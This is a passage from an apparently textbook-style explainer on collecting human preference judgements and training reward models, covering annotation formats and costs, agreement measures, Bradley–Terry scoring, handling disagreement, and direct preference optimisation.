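In a comparison the same person judges both responses, so a generous or harsh standard affects both equally. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish two things more reliably than they put a value on one. But a comparison alone does not record how much better the winner is, or whether either response is good. Stiennon and colleagues recovered some of this information by having annotators rate on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to choose the best of four responses. The annotator then reads the prompt only once, and each choice shows that the winner beats three others.

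Annotators can also score each response against a rubric. Yang and colleagues tested this method against pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks. They instructed a language model to write responses that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. Then 51 practising lawyers either compared pairs of responses or scored each response with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

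| Method | Gave the intended better response the win | Median time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 66.9% | 1.92 minutes |
| Rubric | 54.2% | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would score 50%, so the rubrics did little better than chance. About three-quarters of the time, two responses of different quality got the same points on a given criterion. But the better responses were usually also longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths in 300 follow-up comparisons, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Length may be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer covers more cases, so this doesn't prove the lawyers wrong. Still, much of the comparisons' lead may come from a feature that is very easy to see. Unlike comparisons, rubrics also show why a response lost points.

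Comparisons do not suit every question. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) wanted to know whether a reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. A yes-or-no question worked better than a comparison because annotators in a pilot struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, and forcing them to choose added noise.

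Users of a product provide judgements for free. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which let readers rate a translation from one to five stars. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button collects coarser ratings. Users usually rate a single response rather than compare several, and they may be systematically harsher or kinder than experts. But Nguyen and colleagues found that a translation model could still learn from an automatic translation score that they had made coarse, noisy and skewed to imitate human ratings.

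In a richer format, annotators mark the passages they like or dislike and say why. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found that this took 455 seconds for a pair of long answers, compared with 419 for a plain comparison. Annotators spend most of the time reading, so adding the detail takes only slightly longer.

### The price of a million scores

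Suppose a training run needs scores for a million responses, and a person takes two minutes over each. Scoring them all would take one person about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Ziegler and colleagues used two million responses in each run. Harder material takes longer. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 419 seconds per comparison, and at that rate a million comparisons would take 116,000 hours, or 58 years of full-time work.

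The median advertised rate for this kind of work was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* from the job board AITraining.jobs, which drew on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. At that rate, 33,000 hours would cost about $1.7 million. Specialists can cost much more. *The AI Training Rate Card*, also from AITraining.jobs, lists typical rates of $24 to $300 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers. At $400 an hour, scoring a million responses would cost over $13 million. These are advertised rates, so they exclude whatever the platforms charge the laboratories on top.

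The price of a single judgement depends mostly on how much there is to read. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each label on whether a short TikTok comment was hateful cost about 8 cents. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that each comparison of chatbot responses costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on the labour costs of an earlier project. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study made 3,069 judgements in about 242 hours. Some worked unpaid, but at rates of $125 to $1,000 an hour, the lawyers' time was worth about $48,500, or $16 a judgement.

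Collections of human judgements are therefore usually much smaller than a million. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours, and Subasic and colleagues gathered 153,578 labels from annotators who each saw short conversations. Judgements from a language model are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues generated conversations and had a model compare the responses for 1 to 2 cents per comparison. When they trained models directly on the preferred responses, a few hundred dollars of this synthetic data did as well as $13,000 of human data on some tasks and better on others. However, another language model scored the results, which may have biased them towards the model-labelled data.

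AI companies have nonetheless paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor, a company that recruits such professionals, says that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. One worker in the feature spent several hours on each task, writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of what made each answer ideal. This is slow, but a written criterion can be applied to every response a model gives to the question, whereas a score applies to only one response.

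For companies with budgets of that size, $1.7 million for a training run is affordable. Time is harder to buy.

### Waiting for people during training

Training cannot take its next step until the current batch of responses has scores. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising runs used batches of 512 responses. If 100 people had divided the scoring between them, at two minutes per response, a batch would have taken about ten minutes, and the two million responses in a run would have taken four weeks of round-the-clock shifts. Developers also repeat runs many times to try different settings, and each run would need new scores because the policy writes different responses.

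Ziegler and colleagues therefore asked people to judge only a small sample of the policy's latest writing, and retrained the reward model 19 times as the judgements came in. Because the policy changes fastest at first, they scheduled three-quarters of the additional labels to arrive by the halfway point. If the annotators fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up.

Labelling, reward model training and policy training were difficult to run at the same time, because a bug in any one of them stopped all three. Quality control was also worse, because by the time the researchers noticed careless labelling, they had often already trained the reward model on it. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, by gathering judgements, training the reward model, training the policy against the fixed reward model, and then gathering judgements of the new policy's responses.

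Stiennon and colleagues used this approach in 2020. They had time to train annotators, discuss difficult cases with them and check their work before using it. With this approach, however, the reward model goes out of date between batches.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same answer. It depends on how many answers there are to choose from, since two people guessing at random agree half the time between two responses but only a quarter of the time among four. A corrected measure, called kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that people achieve:

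kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives kappa for the two early OpenAI studies, assuming that someone guessing would choose each option equally often.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
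| Ziegler and colleagues, with annotators on positive style | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, with annotators on summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, with annotators | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |

Researchers in the later study agreed with each other a much higher percentage of the time, but after correcting for chance, agreement among researchers was about the same in both studies. The real improvement was in agreement between researchers and annotators. Stiennon and colleagues had worked hard on this, with paid training, a shared chat room, video calls and regular feedback. The 77% agreement between annotators and researchers therefore partly measures how well the annotators had learned the researchers' standard. The margins of error, 2 and 4 points, are too large to show that annotators agreed with researchers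 more than researchers agreed with each other.

Chance agreement also rises when one answer is much more common than the other, so a percentage alone can make a lopsided set of answers look reliable. Two people who each pick the first response 90% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of cases. In Banerjee and colleagues' results, for example, two human annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, for a kappa of 0.58, while two model judges agreed on 84% but had a kappa of only 0.44.

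People comparing two responses commonly agree 70% to 80% of the time. The annotators for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, agreed 72.6% of the time across a wide range of requests. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study agreed with most of the other lawyers about which quality level was better in 66.2% of cases, though they usually saw different versions of the responses.

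### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

High agreement within one group does not guarantee that another group would agree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each comparison, with ties allowed. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so about half would need a rule for combining their judgements into a single expert label.

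To avoid this, Jha looked only at the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups still gave different answers on 23.6% of these items. In most of those cases one group called a tie and the other chose a winner, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 items (about 265) they chose opposite winners. The figures were similar in a second dataset, where the creators of a chatbot test called MT-Bench and a group of recruited experts had judged the same responses. Those groups differed on 30.5% of 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

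Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because items on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. But some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowd workers had the same standards. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and everyone independently gets it wrong 17% of the time, which would make any two people agree on 72% of cases. Sometimes both people in a pair would be wrong, so among items where both pairs are unanimous, the pairs would pick opposite winners nearly 8% of the time. The 9.2% is therefore good evidence that a label depends on who gave it, but weak evidence that experts and crowd workers have different standards.

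Despite these reversals, the six models ranked in the same order under the experts' labels as under the crowd's. A model's win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in its favour can cancel those against it. Switching groups moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, too little to change the order.

Jha shows that this stability was partly luck. Two of the models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly drew new samples of the items and ranked the models again, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the probability of at least one change would be 86%, and with twenty a change would be almost certain. Public rankings often contain more models than that. A reward model has even less protection, because it learns from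 individual comparisons rather than from the average.

The choice of group also affects tests of automatic scorers. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the comparisons with the responses in both orders. When a model gave the same verdict both times, Jha checked how often it matched each group.

| Model judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
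| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. When Jha included the items where a judge changed its verdict when the order changed, the differences shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges the true difference could be zero. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but could not check this. Whatever the cause, a developer can make the same judge look better or worse by choosing which people to compare it with.

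### Why nine annotators could agree almost perfectly

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports far higher agreement. Nine annotators scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and the correlation between pairs of annotators averaged 0.967. A correlation of 1 would mean that two people's scores rise and fall exactly in line with each other.

The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and the questions included factual ones and mathematics. The model probably failed many questions completely and got a few right, so the annotators had obvious differences to score. The correlation between annotators' scores depends heavily on how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose each person's score is the response's true quality plus a personal error of about 5 points. If true quality typically varies by 30 points either side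 of the average, two people's scores will have a correlation of 0.97. If it varies by only 5 points, the correlation will be 0.5, even though the people's errors are the same size.

Tiwari also reports a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine annotators' scores. This is not separate evidence of agreement, because averaging cancels much of the individual error, and a standard formula predicts 0.996 for nine people whose scores have a correlation of 0.967. Even allowing for the weak responses, 0.967 is surprisingly high compared with the agreement in the ratings that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and it would be rash to expect similar agreement on two good responses from a current model.

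Other studies also find that agreement depends on how far apart the responses are in quality. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected ratings of text and speech. One person's rating gave the same winner as the whole panel's on 76% to 78% of prompts when a model judged the responses to be far apart, and on 49% to 52% when it judged them to be close. Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement rates ranging from 65% for their least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

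Jha's results seem to contradict this, since experts and crowd workers differed about equally often whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. But Jha measured the gap between the models' overall performance. A strong model and a weak one can give equally good answers to a particular prompt, so that gap is a poor measure of how hard an individual comparison is.

This makes training harder as the policy improves, because more of its responses are good and the comparisons that matter most are the ones people agree on least.

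### Error, ambiguity and different values

People can disagree because someone was careless, because the responses are hard to rank, or because they want different things from a response. Each of these causes calls for a different use of the labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, separates random variation from systematic differences that a model could learn to predict.

If an annotator was careless, there is a right answer and the label is wrong. Asking more people and taking the majority helps, as does training or replacing the annotator. To help detect carelessness, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements to see which parts of the responses they read, reread or skipped. Someone who skipped half a response has probably made a mistake, while someone who reread both may just have found the choice difficult.

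When a case is truly ambiguous, collecting more labels gives a better estimate of how people divide but does not produce a consensus. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people continued to disagree about what a sentence implies as more ratings were collected. Stiennon and colleagues give an example from their own data. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was afraid of crying while trying on dresses, because she had no mother to go with her, and that she was struggling to organise her bridesmaids. One summary mentioned both problems but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out the bridesmaids. Four annotators preferred the first and three the second. A label from just one of them would have recorded a clear preference, even though the group was almost evenly split.

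Some ambiguity comes from the instructions, and developers can remove it by adding a rule. A rule that accuracy always comes before coverage would have settled the wedding example. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons with each other. So people can reach a common standard, but that standard is then partly the developers' own choice.

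People who read carefully and understand the question can still disagree because their values differ. One person may want a blunt answer and another a gentle one, and what people consider offensive depends partly on their beliefs and identity. In these cases, a single label depends on whom the developer asked. Asking more people from the same group will measure that group's preference more precisely, but it won't show what anyone else prefers.

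Agreement figures alone often cannot show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. On the comparisons that several people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that replacing one annotator's label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators and researchers all made independent mistakes 17% of the time, the majority label should reach about 78%. If instead everyone agreed on some comparisons and split evenly on the others, a majority vote would not raise agreement, so even splits probably did not cause most of the disagreement. But the figures would look the same if nobody made mistakes and, on each comparison, 17% of people had different tastes from the rest. The majority vote would then be removing a minority's opinion rather than mistakes.

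Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the others did not improve their reward model, and low-confidence labels were still worth including. Collecting one label is a sensible use of money for summaries, where most people want roughly the same thing. It is harder to defend for advice on moral or political questions, where a second label may reveal real disagreement.

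The people who supply these labels are not a random sample of those who will use the model. Of the 21 annotators who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The InstructGPT researchers hired about 40 contractors and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, which does not ensure that those groups are represented. Stiennon and colleagues argue that where people may disagree about how a model should behave, researchers should hire annotators from the groups the model will affect rather than treat their own labels as the standard.

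Developers can at least record who gave each label. Jha could not compare groups of annotators in two further datasets because one had only one annotator per conversation and the other was released with only combined scores. A reward model combines all these judgements into one score, and without the individual labels no one can tell whose preferences that score reflects.

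## How is a reward model trained from human comparisons, and what does its score mean?

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then use its scores to train the policy.

The method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. One network learned to predict the answers, while another learned to act in ways that earned high predicted scores. The clips covered less than 1% of what the system did, and each comparison took three to five seconds. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to define with a formula.

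In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modelling as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. For example, someone who could never steer a robot's joints through a backflip can still recognise one.

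Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

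Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook, describes the usual design. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. As the network reads, it produces a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. An ordinary language model has a final layer that turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with one that returns a single number:

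r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state at the last token of the response, and w₁ to w_d are learned weights. The score uses the last token because the network processes text from left to right, so only that token's hidden state covers the whole prompt and response. The new weights start at random values, so the first scores are meaningless. Training then adjusts these weights and usually the rest of the network.

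### The Bradley–Terry model

Training a network normally requires a target for each output, but no one has told the reward model what score a response should get. People have only said which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects scores to such choices. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that people choose A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

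P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted what a person chose. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.18 ≈ 1.70. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

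The size of each adjustment depends on how surprising the choice was. If the person chose A, the adjustment widens the gap in proportion to 0.18, the probability the model had given to B. If the person chose B, the adjustment narrows or reverses the gap in proportion to 0.82, the probability it had given to A. The model therefore learns little from comparisons it already predicts correctly and with confidence.

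Careless answers to easy comparisons can therefore also do a lot of damage. If the score gap is 6 and someone clicks the wrong button, the loss is 6.0. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, and the loss never exceeds 3.0. The standard loss for language models doesn't include this assumption.

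Developers can also get many comparisons from one ranking. The InstructGPT researchers asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely and predicted new ones less well. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. Putting all the comparisons from one ranking into the same training step prevented the overfitting and saved computing time, because the network had to process each response only once.

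### Scores are relative

If we add 10 to both scores in the example, they become 12.0 and 10.5. The gap is still 1.5, so the predicted probability and the loss do not change. Therefore, only the gap between two scores has meaning.

| Gap between A and B | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 95% |

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A gap of 1 between rewards corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

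Score gaps add up, so the model can predict preferences between pairs that no one has compared. If A is 1.5 above B and B is 1.0 above C, then A is 2.5 above C, and the model predicts that 92% of people will choose A over C. Real preferences don't always add up this way. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

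Scores for different prompts are even harder to compare. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so we could add 10 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. A score of 4.0 for a poem and 2.0 for a piece of legal advice does not show that the poem is better. Developers often choose a zero point, but shifting every score in the dataset by the same amount does not make scores comparable across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used such a shift to make the human-written reference summaries average zero.

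This mismatch doesn't affect the training step described earlier, but it matters when developers use a reward model to filter a dataset, keeping only the best responses across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on this task using 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Choosing 30% of the responses at random would give an average rating of 2.83. The 30% with the highest reward model scores had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model.

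The researchers then removed differences in score level between prompts by subtracting from each score the average score of a separate set of responses to the same prompt. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better responses, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not require them to.

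Three of the six models had learned from ratings of single responses, which, unlike comparisons, set a level for each prompt. But the three that had learned from comparisons lost at least as much, between 0.15 and 0.33 points. The same network scores responses to every prompt, so a feature that lowers the score of a bad response to one prompt probably lowers the scores of similar responses to others. This makes scores from different prompts roughly comparable in practice, though not necessarily for any particular pair of prompts.

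Developers who need such comparisons can train a reward model to make them. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on each prompt's average rating as well as the rating differences between its responses, the models selected responses that were about 0.1 points better than when trained on the differences alone. Accuracy in comparing responses to the same prompt fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.3% for the larger model.

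### What happens to disagreement

If 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model gives the same scores whether 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or everyone mildly prefers A and would choose it seven times out of ten. A policy that always writes A will badly disappoint 30% of people in the first case and hardly anyone in the second.

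Many developers discard the 70/30 split and record only that A won. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model to score A far above B. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how common such splits are. Excluding comparisons where no one felt strongly, they found that annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another set of human judgements. They read samples of these cases, and more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. For example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

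The reward models in the study barely distinguished these cases from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when they had strong but opposing preferences. A leading public reward model with 27 billion parameters gave its favoured response an average winning probability of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training a policy on such scores pushes it almost as strongly towards one side of a divided question as towards a response that everyone likes.

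Some newer reward models represent disagreement separately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response both an average score r and a spread s, which measures how much opinions of it vary. The predicted share choosing A is then

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. With the same gap between averages, a small spread means that nearly everyone chooses A, and a large one means that people are almost evenly divided.

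Comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add a rough label to each response, such as bad, normal or good, which shows whether its quality passes a lower and a higher threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If responses of a certain kind pass the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, their average is 1 and their spread is 1. If they pass the lower threshold 69% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, their average is still 1 but their spread is 2.

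These labels improved most results. Fang and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer3, a newer collection in the same series, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons in which one response is known to be better. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 79.4% accuracy, and adding the labels raised this to 83.8%. On a second test, the labels raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 61.4%, and they lowered it from 59.3% to 58.2% when the models were trained on MultiPref instead. The labels also came from a strong language model, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge of quality rather than from better treatment of disagreement.

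*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models at once. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, reward models carrying 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed depends on how closely the shares must match, not on how many people there are. In tests on four datasets, two to four models were often enough to match the annotators' split better than any scorer that only picks a winner.

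An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split, so that is an easy test. The more important advantage is that a developer can train a separate policy on each reward model, then show users several answers or let them choose the policy that suits them. But the method needs several judgements of each comparison, which many datasets lack.

### The 2020 summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues applied the whole process to summarization, a task small enough to examine closely. They took 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries, and first trained a language model to imitate those summaries. They then repeated a cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training the policy against it. Annotators compared summaries from the current policy, the imitation-trained model, the post's writer and other sources. Each reward model started from the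 imitation-trained model with a new final layer, and learned from all the comparisons collected so far.

Collecting the 64,832 comparisons and training the policies both took substantial resources. Reinforcement learning for the largest policy, which had 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor).

The policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of comparisons with the human-written references, more than a much larger imitation-trained model did. The largest policy won about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. Annotators gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from an imitation-trained model of equal size. The improvement was greatest in coverage.

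The study does not show that money is better spent on comparisons than on examples, because its imitation-trained models learned from summaries Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to commission good summaries to train on at the same expense as the comparisons.

The reward models had a clearer advantage over ROUGE. When both summaries came from imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with the annotators about 57% of the time. When both came from a policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the reward models still agreed with annotators 62% of the time. The researchers also used each scorer to pick the best of many summaries. As the number of candidates grew, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when they picked with ROUGE than with the reward models. Optimizing hard enough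 against any of these scorers, whether by selection or training, eventually made the summaries worse.

### How it scores text that no one has judged

A reward model can score new responses because every response passes through the same network. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in the hidden state measures how well a summary's claims are supported by the post it summarizes. Each time an annotator rejects a summary with an invented detail, training increases the weight on that number. This raises the scores of all well-supported summaries, including summaries of posts that no annotator has read. The model learned to represent such features mostly in pretraining, by predicting highly varied text, so training on the comparisons mainly has to determine how much each feature affects the score.

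Several of Stiennon and colleagues' tests support this explanation. Their larger reward model, trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, agreed with annotators about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). When people made small edits to improve summaries, the reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

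Reward models also predict the choices of new people fairly well. The InstructGPT researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. But all the annotators came through the same hiring process, so the choices of people less like them might be harder to predict.

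A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more comparisons. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. If that rate continued, going from 64,000 comparisons to a million would add only about four points. This fits the idea that much of a reward model's ability comes from the language model it is built on.

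A reward model applies accidental patterns from its training comparisons to new text, just as it applies useful ones. Annotators in the 2020 study often preferred longer summaries, and the reward model learned to favour length too strongly. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that if most winning responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant.

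### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can also pick up preferences that no annotator expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave its highest to versions of "Freedom".

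The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The difference was moderate, and relationship words did well in both families. They made up an average of 5 of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma and 3.67 for Llama, while achievement words made up none for Gemma and 2.33 for Llama.

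Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, before reward training. To test whether human preferences could remove it, they trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the two models moved closer together for the first third of training and then stopped converging, leaving a clear difference.

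The Llama and Gemma models became close to each other only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that was not enough for models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Two public reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may also have preserved its values. MultiPref and the dataset from Stiennon and colleagues each contain far fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

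One-word answers are very different from the advice users normally read, so the effect on a finished assistant could be larger or smaller than these tests suggest. Even so, a developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy is also choosing some of the values that will go into the reward. Adding annotators will not reveal these values, because they come from the base model.

### Direct preference optimisation

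Developers can also learn from comparisons without building a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which an earlier section applied to responses A, B and C:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy, π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z(x) would require the reward of every possible response, which is impractical. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

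r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for A and B. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(π*(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π₀(B | x)))

Every quantity left in this formula is a probability that a language model can calculate. Developers can therefore replace π* with the policy they are training, then adjust that policy to lower the usual loss on human comparisons. The policy's implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability at the start of training.

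Suppose β = 0.1 and we want the gap of 1.5 from the earlier example. The two logarithms must then differ by 15, so A must become about 3.3 million times more probable relative to B. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a small change in each token is enough. If B's probability stays the same and A has 200 tokens, each token of A needs to become about 8% more probable on average.

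As with an ordinary reward model, training adjusts the model more for comparisons that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. They tested the full method with models of up to 6 billion parameters on controlling the sentiment of text, summarising posts and holding conversations. It did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and was much simpler to run because the policy did not have to generate new responses during training.

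"Direct Preference Optimization" also proves that, under mild assumptions, any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model can be written as an implicit reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Comparisons do not determine that constant, so in theory the method loses no generality.

In practice, direct preference optimisation gives up the main advantage of a separate scorer, which can score the new kinds of response that the policy begins to write as it changes during training. The policy learns only from the stored pairs. The implicit reward can score new text afterwards, but *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out that its quality depends on how well the language model generates text. Direct preference optimisation also combines what to achieve and how to achieve it in one network. Leike and colleagues wanted to keep the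 two separate, partly so that developers could inspect the goal and reuse it with a better policy.

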